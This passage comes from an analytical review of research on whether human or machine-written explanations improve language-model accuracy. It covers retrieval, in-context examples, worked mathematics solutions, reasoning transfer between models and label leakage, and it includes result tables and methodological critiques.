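1. The model can infer relevant hidden information better from the input and an explanation together than from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature links new inputs to the explanations that fit them.
3. Some explanations are relevant enough to other examples to help predict their labels.
4. The classifier already knows how to interpret the explanations or can learn to do so from the data.
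5. The classifier is good enough before the retriever starts training.
6. The retriever is good enough before the classifier starts training.

Condition 1 concerns whether explanations can help in principle, and the others concern whether a system can learn to retrieve and use them. Hase and Bansal suggest that at least one condition fails on e-SNLI, SemEval and TACRED, but they don't identify which. In the table below, the failures on the counting task are experimental results, but all the judgments about human-written data are conjecture.

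| Condition | Failure shown on the counting task | e-SNLI (conjecture) | SemEval and TACRED (conjecture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New information | Explanations added nothing when there were few hidden tasks | Likely to fail, since RoBERTa knows most of the facts | May fail, since explanations mostly point to words in the sentence |
| 2. Easy link | Accuracy fell to 54.7% without the index | Probably met through shared topics | Met only where similar phrases recur |
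| 3. Relevance to other examples | Gains were smaller when similar index values had unrelated pairs | Probably met for some pairs | Likely to fail, since there are few explanations and most are narrow |
| 4. Interpretation | Accuracy was about 75% with only the right numbers | Unclear | Unclear, since explanations include word-distance rules |
| 5. Initial classifier | Training both models from the start failed | Unclear | Can't be the only problem |
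| 6. Initial retriever | Noise or ordinary RoBERTa prevented learning | Unclear | Unclear |

For e-SNLI, condition 1 seems the most likely to fail, judging by the examples that Hase and Bansal print. One pair has a premise about a baby who wants to play with a guitar and the hypothesis "A blonde baby." The explanation of the neutral label is "Not all babies are blonde." Another pair has the explanation "Not all girls have blonde hair." A retriever could easily match these two pairs by topic, and the second explanation suits the first pair quite well. But RoBERTa almost certainly doesn't need that explanation to learn that hair color varies.

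Condition 4 is harder to judge. Classifiers can predict e-SNLI labels almost perfectly from the pairs' own explanations, so they can clearly use some of the wording. That doesn't show that they can apply a fact from one pair's explanation to another pair.

Condition 3 looks weakest on the relation datasets. SemEval has only about 11 explanations per label, and TACRED has about 4. Many of the explanations are also narrow. For example, one requires the exact phrase "originates from an," so it doesn't fit a sentence with "emerged from."

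This conjecture would be fairly easy to check, because Wang, Qin and colleagues' 2019 method already converts such explanations into rules that a program can apply. Counting the test sentences that satisfy at least one rule would show how often an explanation fits exactly. The count would miss looser similarities that a neural model could use, so a low count would be suggestive but not conclusive.

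Condition 5 can't explain the whole result on these datasets. Hase and Bansal also tested a simplified version of ELV that leaves the retriever unchanged, so there is no retriever training to fail, and it also didn't improve accuracy. Poor initial retrieval could still have affected both systems.

A direct test would imitate the ideal retriever from the counting task by having people choose the most helpful training explanation for each of several hundred new examples, without seeing the examples' labels. If these explanations improved a classifier that had learned to use explanations, the original system was probably retrieving the wrong ones. Otherwise, the retriever would not be the main problem.

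An example's own explanation would appear to satisfy Condition 1 just by stating the label, so a test of this condition needs explanations that don't leak the label or that come from other examples.

Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, point out that the score in tests like this depends on both how much information an explanation contains and how easily the model being tested can use it. For example, the explanations with 5 added to each number contain the same information as the originals, but RoBERTa needed more data to use them. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is uninformative.

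### Limits of the counting task

The counting task satisfies condition 1 by design. A model can't learn in pretraining that 962 goes with 80 and 40, because Hase and Bansal paired these numbers at random. Human explanations, however, often contain facts that a pretrained model has already seen many times. The 37-point gain therefore shows that RoBERTa can use retrieved information it didn't learn in pretraining, but it is little evidence of how often human explanations supply such information.

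The explanations are also much tidier than human ones. Each follows the same format, and every training sequence has one. In the relation datasets, few training examples have an explanation, and the writers expressed similar ideas differently. The errors in the noisy explanations cancel out when averaged, but human errors may not, because several people can share the same misconception.

The experiments used RoBERTa, which needed fine-tuning to process the number format. Current language models can follow written instructions without such training. One given "count only 80s and 40s" in words would very likely interpret it correctly, so the failure with the shortened explanation may be specific to older models and bare numbers. Conditions 5 and 6 also partly reflect the training method. A system that combines an existing retriever with a prompted language model doesn't train the two together,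 although its retriever still has to find suitable text.

The six conditions are best treated as possible causes to investigate. They come from one task and one family of models, so there may be other conditions. A small benefit remains possible on human-written data, so a condition may have failed only partly there.

### Two opposing predictions

Hase and Bansal expected explanations to give language models new information less often as the models store more knowledge. But they also expected models to benefit more from the explanations that do, as they become better at interpreting explanations and task descriptions.

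These effects can cancel out. Suppose a weaker model lacks the necessary information on 60% of examples and can use an explanation in 30% of those cases. Explanations then help it on 18% of all examples. If a stronger model lacks the information on only 20% of examples but can use an explanation in 90% of those cases, explanations also help it on 18%. The net effect of model progress therefore depends on how much information the explanations contain that the model lacks.

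Recent results fit both predictions. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (Arabzadeh, Ma et al., 2026) retrieved reasoning that a model had written for other problems. On competition mathematics, this raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 53.3% to 80.0%, but the stronger GPT-5's only from 86.7% to 91.7%. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) gave AI agents written instructions for types of tasks, after screening out instructions that revealed answers. The agents gained most in areas that pretraining probably covers poorly, as the first prediction implies. But the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1 points, compared with an average of 16.6, which suggests that a model also needs some ability to use the instructions.

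## Do explained examples in a prompt help large language models?

In in-context learning, a large language model picks up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any further training. Each example can also have an explanation. With k examples, the model estimates

p(y | x, (x₁, e₁, y₁), …, (x_k, e_k, y_k)),

where x is the new input, which has no explanation of its own.

A prompt for the reception question might contain the hamburger question, its answer "have fun", and the explanation about a good time with friends. Like a retrieved explanation, this explanation justifies a different answer, so it can't leak the new one. Unlike retrieved explanations, the examples in a prompt are usually the same for every test question. If the explanations raise accuracy here, the gain is real, but its cause is an open question.

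### Three possible causes

Explanations in a prompt may give the model information about the task. For example, e-SNLI explanations show that a pair is neutral whenever the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. The control, as with retrieved explanations, is to swap the explanations among the examples and see whether accuracy falls.

The examples may also just teach the model to write its answer in the form that the scoring program expects. A researcher can isolate this effect by scoring the same outputs twice, once strictly and once with a method that accepts an answer in any form.

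Finally, when the examples in a prompt explain each answer before giving it, a model will usually do the same, and working through the steps can help. This is called chain-of-thought prompting. One control puts the explanations after the answers, so the model writes its answer first and its explanation can't affect that answer. Another control asks the model to think step by step without examples.

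### The first results

In 2022, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues published *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* They wrote explanations for examples from 40 difficult tasks and tested models with up to 280 billion parameters. The explanations came after the answers, so the models didn't write out any reasoning before answering. In the control prompts, the explanations had scrambled words, belonged to other examples, or were true statements that explained nothing. Real explanations did better than these controls, which suggests that they helped by giving the models information about the task. Only large models benefited, and the benefit grew when the researchers tuned the explanations on a small validation set.

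Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, found less consistent gains. They tested four models on e-SNLI, a difficult version of the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, and a synthetic task. Each synthetic example states who knows whom and who has which job, then asks a question such as "Who hangs out with a student?" The explanation repeats the two sentences that give the answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, when explanations came before or after the answers, compared with the same kind of prompt without explanations.

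| Model | Synthetic, before | Synthetic, after | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | e-SNLI, before | e-SNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175B) | −10.9 | −0.3 | +2.9 | −6.4 | −4.7 | −0.6 |
| GPT-3 | −2.4 | +1.8 | +5.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | +5.4 |
| InstructGPT | +3.7 | −1.2 | +5.0 | −1.7 | −15.0 | +2.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | +14.9 | +9.1 | +4.7 | −0.5 | +6.5 | +0.3 |

For the first three models, explanations helped in only 7 of 18 comparisons. Each test set had 250 questions, and accuracy also varied with the choice of examples, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

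Only text-davinci-002, the most capable of the four models, gained on all three tasks when the explanations came before the answers. On HotpotQA and e-SNLI, its gains disappeared when the explanations came after the answers, so they must have come from writing an explanation first. On the synthetic task, 9.1 points of its 14.9-point gain remained. The model seems to have learned something about that task from the explanations, probably that it had to combine two sentences.

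The explanations a model writes can be useful even if they don't raise accuracy directly. On the synthetic task, InstructGPT's explanations often cited facts that weren't in the text, and when they did, its answers were usually wrong. Ye and Durrett raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8% by rejecting those answers and taking the model's next candidate.

### Adversarial test sets

An explanation might matter more when superficial cues point to the wrong answer. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on eight adversarial datasets, which contain questions designed to mislead models that rely on such cues. Seven cover natural language inference, and one asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. The prompts had eight examples, mostly from e-SNLI. The averages in the table also include two ordinary test sets: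 SNLI, on which e-SNLI is based, and QQP, another set of paraphrase questions.

| Model | SNLI, no explanations | SNLI, human explanations | Average of all test sets, no explanations | Average of all test sets, human explanations | Average of all test sets, ChatGPT explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 60.0% | 50.3% | 53.5% | 57.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | 67.1% | 72.4% | 59.8% | 59.3% | 65.5% |
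| Vicuna 30B | 65.2% | 67.8% | 61.4% | 59.8% | 65.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.3% | 73.0% | 60.3% | 57.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71.9% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 66.2% | 69.7% |

Human explanations raised accuracy on SNLI for all five models, but they raised the overall average only for Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo, which were also the only models to gain on the adversarial inference sets as a whole. The explanations in the last column, written by ChatGPT, did better. To get them, He and colleagues showed ChatGPT one human-explained example per label, then gave it further labeled examples to explain.

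The human explanations may have done worse because of their style. One test pair has the premise "None of them supported her" and the hypothesis "One of them supported her." With human explanations in its prompt, Zephyr wrote, "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her," which mostly repeats the input. The formulaic sentences that reliably reveal the label in e-SNLI are thus poor examples of how to reason about a new pair.

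The length of the explanations also mattered. ChatGPT wrote long explanations when it had no human ones to imitate, and four of the five models did worse with these than with no explanations. Asking for shorter ones raised Mistral's average from 46.4% to 56.2%. Three of four human raters had preferred ChatGPT's explanations to human ones, so people's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped the models.

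He and colleagues also swapped ChatGPT's explanations among the examples. GPT-3.5-turbo then did worse than with no explanations, so it was clearly sensitive to whether the explanations matched the examples. But the drop may be larger than the benefit of matching explanations, because a model that imitates mismatched examples may write irrelevant explanations itself.

Choosing similar examples for each test question, without explanations, worked better on SNLI but worse on the adversarial inference sets than a fixed prompt with ChatGPT's explanations. With the best selection method, Zephyr scored 79.9% on SNLI, compared with 74.2% for the fixed prompt. On the adversarial sets, it scored 59.7%, compared with 63.7% for the fixed prompt. One would expect this if similar examples help partly by suggesting their own labels, which stops working when test questions are designed to make that shortcut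 fail.

### New but relevant information

In *Explanations explained*, Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) asked which explanations best help models judge how two sentences relate. They gave three models a "hint" explaining the pair being judged, and the hint writers knew the label, so leakage is again possible. The researchers replaced label names and related words such as "contradiction" with a placeholder, but other wording can still reveal the label.

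They expected good explanations to be both relevant to the sentences and new, and tried three measures of this. Cosine similarity compares the vector of the explanation with that of the sentence pair. Entailment probability is a classifier's estimate that the first sentence and the explanation together imply the second. Causal strength compares a cause text C with an effect text E, word by word:

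CS(C, E) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ · |cos(cᵢ, eⱼ)|.

Here cᵢ and eⱼ are word vectors from a model trained on causes and effects, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. The explanation joins whichever of the two sentences gives the higher score.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models, with the correlation between each measure and accuracy. StrategyQA has two labels, as does e-CARE, a set of questions about causes. The other two datasets have three labels, and one of them, e-RTE-3-it, is in Italian.

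| Dataset | No explanation | Human | DeepSeek | Causal strength | Entailment | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 50% | 61% | 95% | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| StrategyQA | 57% | 64% | 85% | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| e-CARE | 50% | 59% | 89% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| e-RTE-3-it | 47% | 50% | 67% | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Explanations written by a small DeepSeek model worked far better than human ones, and causal strength was the best predictor of accuracy. Zaninello and colleagues conclude that explanations help more when they add new and relevant information. The evidence for this is weak, because each correlation rests on at most eight kinds of input per dataset, and some of these were explanations written to contradict the correct label. A measure could therefore correlate with accuracy only because it distinguishes explanations that support the correct label from those that don't.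 None of the measures isolates novelty either, since an explanation that simply repeats the second sentence should get an entailment probability close to 1. The 95% accuracy on e-SNLI is also close to what fine-tuned models achieve from human explanations alone, so the DeepSeek explanations may have done well because they made the label obvious.

### Newer models on classification tasks

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* revisits explained examples, with six per prompt and four models: GPT-4o mini, two versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. On average, human explanations lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 77.3% on ECQA and raised it from 72.4% to 72.6% on e-SNLI. Explanations from these two datasets produce large gains when they describe the test question itself, but essentially none when they describe other questions.

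Swapping the human explanations raised accuracy by only 0.2 points on ECQA but lowered it by 10.6 points on e-SNLI. The baseline prompt used examples that the researchers had selected by how well the model's own explanations matched its behavior. With those examples and human explanations, the model scored 76.2% on e-SNLI, but there is no result for the same examples without explanations, so the examples themselves may account for the improvement.

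Machine-written explanations helped much more on two other tasks, spotting the sarcastic sentence in a pair and evaluating logical expressions made of "true", "false" and operators such as "and". The best explanations raised accuracy from 58.7% to 81.4% on sarcasm and from 67.1% to 91.6% on logic. But asking for step-by-step reasoning without any examples gave 75.2% and 80.6%, so much of the gain probably comes from reasoning before answering.

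Human explanations can still be better than machine-written ones when the number of examples is the same. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) compared prompts for judging trial reports and found that one example with a human explanation led to higher accuracy than one with a machine-written explanation. Five examples with machine-written explanations did best, and they are much cheaper to produce.

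### Worked solutions in mathematics

The controls are clearest in mathematics, where a worked solution serves as the explanation. GSM8K is a set of school word problems with solutions written by people. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put 1 to 16 of these solutions in the prompts of three models. They scored the results strictly, by looking for the answer after a particular marker, and leniently, by asking the model to restate the final answer of the solution it had just written.

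| Model | No examples | No examples, "Let's think step by step" | Human solutions, best result | One human solution, strict scoring | One human solution, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 10.6% | 78.0% |

The last two columns score the same solutions, so the difference between them comes entirely from format. Between one example and sixteen, Qwen's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 81.1% with strict scoring, which looks like learning, but fell from 86.9% to 84.5% with lenient scoring.

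Llama gained 13 points when given human solutions as examples, about as much as the 14 it gained from the phrase "Let's think step by step." Mathstral, which already writes out its steps, lost almost 10 points with human solutions. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that it had to adapt to an unfamiliar style while solving the problem.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, reached similar conclusions with more models. Common scoring software took the last number in each output as the answer, which penalized models that had no examples of the expected format. After the researchers corrected this, examples rarely helped recent models, but Llama 2 7B and other old or very small models still benefited. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference to Qwen2.5 models, so the content of the solutions can't have mattered much.

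Examples in a prompt can change which problems a model gets right even when its overall accuracy stays about the same. Of 1,319 GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 91 wrong both with eight examples and without any. It got another 92 wrong only without examples and 91 wrong only with them, so the examples changed whether it was right on 183 problems.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models learn in training to write a long chain of thought before they answer, so they no longer need an example to prompt them to do it. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models closely matching example problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Accuracy fell for all five. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, a set of difficult science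 questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 8 points.

The models often treated the new problem as if it were the example. In one case, where both problems used the digits 1 to 8, the model took the example's rule for making two numbers nearly equal and applied it to a question about divisibility by 22. When Wang and colleagues let a model reason with the example in view and then removed the example before the final answer, accuracy partly recovered but stayed below its level without examples.

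Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, report the opposite. With five worked examples, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 10.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024. But the 10.0% baseline is suspiciously low, since the 8-billion-parameter model in the same series scored 36.7% without examples. Adding examples lowered the smaller model's score to 23.3%. The larger model stopped to reconsider an average of 414 times per problem without examples and fewer than 3 times with them. The examples may have helped only by reducing this repetition, which would be useful but would not show that the model learned from the explanations in them.

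The average benefit of human-written explanations has mostly disappeared on familiar classification and mathematics tasks. The evidence on reasoning models is less direct because Wang and colleagues used machine-written solutions and these comparisons don't include the strongest models of 2026.

Task information could still matter when a task is unfamiliar. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) reports that asking models to reason when predicting dementia from medical histories barely improved their ranking of patients by risk (AUC rose from 0.552 to 0.563). Adding five examples with reasoning by GPT-5.4 raised the AUC to 0.648. Qwen3-8B, one of the models, mentioned neurological signs or delirium in 80% of cases with the examples and 13% without them, so the examples apparently showed it what to look for. The paper doesn't report a control with the same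 five examples but no reasoning.

Written rules can also supply such information. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classifies speakers from text, removing detailed labeling rules from the prompt caused larger losses for Gemini 2.5 Flash on five of nine labels. In the same study, 76% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations for one label discussed the example in the prompt instead of the text it was supposed to classify.

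The newest models can learn an unfamiliar task from examples without reasoning first. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) had models track positions in a network whose points were named after fruit, and limited them to a one-word reply. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 solved examples that had no explanations. Explanations would therefore have to improve on what the model already learns from questions and answers alone.

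## When does an example's own explanation help without revealing the answer?

In the coin example, a model needs both the hidden fact b and the input x to work out the label. An explanation written for a specific example can help in the same way if it adds information the model lacks and is useful only together with the input. For practical use, someone must also be able to supply it at test time without knowing the answer. Few experiments meet all three conditions.

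### Background knowledge in QuaRTz

QuaRTz comes closest to giving explanations that help without revealing the answer, because Tafjord and colleagues took its sentences from a large corpus before anyone had written the questions. In one question, Will found water 10 meters from shore and Eric found water 2 meters from shore, and the task is to choose whose water likely contains the least nutrients. According to the accompanying text, most nutrients reach the ocean from land, so water near the shore tends to have more of them. The text doesn't mention Will or Eric, so someone who saw only the text and their names would have to guess. The question alone doesn't show whether nutrients increase or decrease with distance from the shore. A reader with both can work out that Will's water, which is farther out, should have fewer nutrients. If the question asked for the most nutrients, the same text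 would lead to Eric.

The flipped questions extend this protection to most of the dataset. When both questions in a pair have the same options, a rule that ignores the question is right on only one of them.

Sun and colleagues trained T5 with these sentences attached to different shares of the 2,696 training questions.

| Training questions with a sentence | Approximate number | Accuracy with a sentence at test | Accuracy without one |
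|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain T5) | 0 | 38.27% | 70.88% |
| 5% | 135 | 67.86% | 66.20% |
| 10% | 270 | 70.58% | 67.81% |
| 20% | 540 | 69.73% | 67.99% |
| 30% | 810 | 71.51% | 67.13% |
| 100% | 2,696 | 81.51% | 64.67% |

The relevant baseline, plain T5 without sentences, scored 70.88%. Training with 5% of the sentences left T5 three points lower, even when each test question came with its sentence. T5 clearly improved only when every training question had a sentence, with a gain of 10.6 points, about five times its standard error on the 784 test questions.

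T5 needed far less training to benefit from explanations that leak the answer. Training with about 490 shuffled ECQA explanations raised its accuracy from 57.00% to 86.35%, while training with about 540 QuaRTz sentences left its accuracy slightly below the baseline. The tasks differ in other ways, but one would expect this contrast if copying an answer is easier to learn than applying a fact.

Plain T5 scored 38.27% when it received sentences at test, well below the 50% expected from guessing. T5 writes out its answer, so some of its outputs may have matched neither option. Compared with that score, even training with 5% of the sentences would look like a gain of almost 30 points. The 47% gain on CoS-E's non-leaking explanations comes from the same kind of comparison.

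Tafjord and colleagues had found a similar benefit with BERT, which they trained on a large set of reading comprehension questions before fine-tuning it on QuaRTz. It scored 68.8% from the questions alone and 79.8% when also given each question's own sentence. Results on the flipped questions suggest that BERT did more than match words. In the original questions, workers had mostly kept the direction of the sentence, for example by asking about more rain when the sentence was about more rain. A model trained only on these did worse than guessing on the flipped ones. After training on both kinds, having the right sentence raised accuracy by 11.7 points on the original questions and 10.5 points on the flipped ones, where matching the direction would usually give the wrong answer.

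QuaRTz also partly meets the condition about test time, because a search engine can use the question to look up a sentence without anyone knowing the answer. When BERT was given one of the 400 sentences found this way, it scored 73.7%. That was 4.9 points above its baseline, a little under half the gain from the right sentence. But the collection was small and always contained a suitable sentence, which wouldn't be guaranteed in a real system. Current models have also probably learned most of these facts already, so they would gain less.

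### Highlights in posts about opioids

Highlights can't add background knowledge, because they only repeat part of the input, but models can still gain from them. One example is an experiment that Yang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2023) first published in *Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts*, and which also appears as a chapter of *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They collected Reddit posts about opioids. The task was to classify each author's own situation as medical use, misuse, addiction, recovery, relapse or not using. For each post, annotators chose a label and highlighted the shortest passage that justified it.

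Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test labeled 1,936 posts for training and 150 for testing. Researchers who study substance use labeled another 442 test posts. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa and T5-11B, the largest version of T5, once with human highlights and once without. They then tested the models trained on highlights by giving them human highlights, highlights from another T5-11B, or a random sentence from the post.

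| Model and test set | Plain baseline | Human highlights | Machine highlights | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, expert labels | 71.4% | 76.6% | 70.3% | 69.6% |
| T5-11B, crowd labels | 80.9% | 84.0% | 78.0% | 68.3% |
| DeBERTa, expert labels | 67.6% | 73.8% | 70.3% | 65.8% |
| DeBERTa, crowd labels | 74.0% | 81.3% | 78.0% | 67.9% |

Human highlights beat random sentences by 7 to 16 points, but they beat the plain baseline by only 3 to 7. The first gap is larger because random sentences lowered accuracy below the baseline in every row. On the expert labels, the gains over the baseline are about twice their standard errors, so they are probably real but uncertain in size.

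Machine highlights lowered T5-11B's accuracy and raised DeBERTa's by 2.7 and 4.0 points. DeBERTa may have benefited from the stronger model's predictions, since the T5-11B that produced the highlights also produced a label for each post. With the highlights, the two classifiers had the same accuracy in each comparison (70.3% and 78.0%). This could happen if both mostly recovered that label from the highlight, although equal accuracies don't prove that their predictions were the same.

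To check for leakage, Yang and colleagues searched the human highlights for words that refer to the label, such as "addicted". They found such words in 5.6% of highlights in the expert test set and 8% in the crowd workers' test set, and concluded that most highlights don't give the label away easily. But this search misses highlights that reveal the label in other words. For example, one writer celebrates 365 days since taking back control, and highlighting that passage would reveal the label "recovery".

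A passage that reveals little by itself can still leak the label because of how it was chosen. In one post, the writer asks if it is safe to mix oxycodone with a few drinks, then adds that they didn't do it. Annotators who disagreed about this post highlighted different passages, one to support "misuse" and one to support "not using". A model that receives only one of these passages as the highlight can predict which label won. In the 37% of cases where the annotators' highlights barely overlapped, Yang and colleagues used the longest one from an annotator who had chosen the majority label, so the gold label helped determine what the model received.

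If highlights work partly by showing which side won, they should help most on disputed posts. With the crowd labels, highlights raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 11.3 points on posts where annotators had disagreed and by 2.9 points where they had been unanimous. T5-11B gained 4.5 and 1.6 points. Each group has only 70 to 80 posts, and disputed posts leave more room for improvement, so the pattern is only suggestive.

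The human highlights may well have also drawn attention to important passages. But the experiment can't separate this benefit from leakage, and nobody can highlight a new post this way without first deciding on its label.

### Reasoning from another model

Three studies from 2026 pass one model's reasoning about a problem to a second model that has to solve the same problem. This reasoning can't leak the gold label because it is generated from the problem alone, but it can include the first model's answer, which the second model can then copy.

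*Reasoning that Travels* separates copying from other help by revealing stronger models' reasoning to weaker models in ten steps. It tested three stronger models and four weaker ones. The weaker models either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning first. The analysis covers cases where the stronger model was right and the weaker one was right at least once. On AIME problems, when the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came after the revealed text contained the answer. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point.

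The weaker models could solve 16% to 46% of the AIME problems on their own, so some of these early successes needed no help. Some could also be luck, since a model gets a new attempt with each portion. The more informative cases are the 494 in which a model failed alone but succeeded with the other model's reasoning before the answer appeared. In about half of them, the reasoning provided an approach, such as a useful equation or a way to split the problem into cases. In most of the others, it provided intermediate results.

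In ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers have many parts, the text can reveal some parts without giving the complete answer. Models that had to answer immediately first succeeded when the text contained 83% of the parts on average, while models that could continue reasoning first succeeded at 38%. The models that continued reasoning must have worked out much of the rest, but a search for the complete answer would have missed the parts the text had given them.

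*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* allows a rough estimate of how much reasoning still helps without the answer. Two small models continued unfinished reasoning from twelve larger ones. The table shows the small models' accuracy, averaged over all twelve larger models and over different lengths of reasoning. The final column shows what share of their improvement over working alone remains after removing every portion of reasoning with a detected answer.

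| Task | Small models alone | With partial reasoning | Only portions without the answer | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 21% | 45% | 43% | 92% |
| Graduate-level science | 26% | 55% | 49% | 81% |
| Law-school admission questions | 20% | 48% | 43% | 85% |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from steps before the answer, though this estimate could be off in either direction. The detectors missed about a quarter of the answers in hand-labeled mathematics sentences and 29% in the law-school ones, so some leaks remain. On the other hand, portions without the answer usually come from earlier in the reasoning and would be less helpful anyway. The accuracies of the small models alone were also measured separately and may not be for exactly the same problems.

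A larger limitation is that these results use only reasoning that led to the right answer, and nobody can guarantee that on a new problem. When the reasoning led to a wrong answer, the small models averaged only 13% in mathematics, 23% in science and 12% on the law-school questions. Those problems were probably harder, but the results show that the benefit depends heavily on the quality of the reasoning.

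In the third study, *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) instead had a separate model delete any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning, then passed the rest between five reasoning models. On 100 medical calculations, the models averaged 29% without any reasoning, 37% to 39% with reasoning from the three stronger models, and 23% or 24% with reasoning from the two weaker ones. The weaker models improved, but GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 45% without reasoning, never did better with another model's text.

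Deleting the stated answer from an explanation doesn't necessarily hide it. If the remaining reasoning ends with "3 + 4", a model only has to add the two numbers to get the deleted 7. Giving models the same reasoning also made them agree with each other in up to 66% of comparisons instead of 25%, including on wrong answers, so they evidently followed the text whether or not it was right.

These explanations are available at test time, but producing them requires running the stronger model. In *Reasoning that Travels*, weaker models given the stronger model's complete reasoning came within 0.2 points of its accuracy on AIME. A user who has already generated that reasoning could take the stronger model's answer instead. Stopping the stronger model early can shorten its reasoning. In one version, it stopped once four weaker models had agreed on an answer twice in a row. This used 74% of its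 reasoning on AIME and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, but it also required running the four weaker models.

### When a person is present anyway

People can also give away part of an answer when they help a system while using it, as with Hase and Bansal's example of an agent that learns new tasks from a person's comments as it works. The user may not mind, but evaluators should credit that part of the answer to the user.

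Suppose a user rules out three of five options. Guessing between the other two would be right 50% of the time instead of 20%. The user has supplied log₂(5/2), or about 1.3, of the 2.3 bits needed to identify one option in five. A fair baseline would be the plain model choosing between the two remaining options. If the system with the hint does no better than that, the hint has helped only by shortening the list.

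The user's time matters as well. Let A be the plain model's accuracy, A_h its accuracy with a hint and A_p the person's own accuracy. If a hint takes t_h seconds and an answer takes t_p seconds, hints give more extra correct answers per second only if

(A_h − A) / t_h > (A_p − A) / t_p.

Writing a hint for a system has no advantage if the person can answer at least as accurately as the system would with the hint, and in no more time than the hint takes to write. In QuaRTz, people given the right sentence answered 95.0% of a sample of questions correctly, while BERT scored 79.8% with the same help. Someone who reads a question and looks up the right sentence for BERT would usually do better to answer the question themselves. In the opioid study, the annotators had already chosen a label when they highlighted a passage, so using that label would be simpler and more accurate.

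The time people spend writing hints could instead be spent labeling training data. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time, or 94% with a hint from a person who is also right 94% of the time. That person takes 50 seconds to write a hint and 20 seconds to answer the question.

| Use of 100,000 seconds | Amount of work | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hints at test time | 2,000 questions | 200 |
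| Direct answers at test time | 5,000 questions | 500 |
| Labels for training | 5,000 examples | 1.28% of all later predictions |

The last row uses the improvement that Hase and Bansal measured for plain RoBERTa when they increased the TACRED training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. At that rate, labels overtake hints after about 15,600 predictions and overtake direct answers after about 39,000. Each answer can also serve as a training label, so the person doesn't have to choose between answering and labeling. The times are invented, but a study of interactive explanations should report real ones, along with the results of both alternatives to hints.

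Finding or writing a hint can be more worthwhile when several questions share it. QuaRTz has almost ten questions for every sentence, so the effort put into each sentence is spread over several questions. A hint that serves only one question has to help enough on that question to justify all the effort.

Hints are most valuable when a person has the missing information but not the answer. For example, someone whose printer has stopped working may know that the trouble began when they replaced their router, without knowing the cause. This information isn't in the input, and a model couldn't learn it from more training labels, but the user can supply it at test time. It is useful only together with the problem.

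Most explanation datasets ask people to justify an answer they already have, but this user isn't explaining a label, and neither were the people who wrote the QuaRTz sentences.
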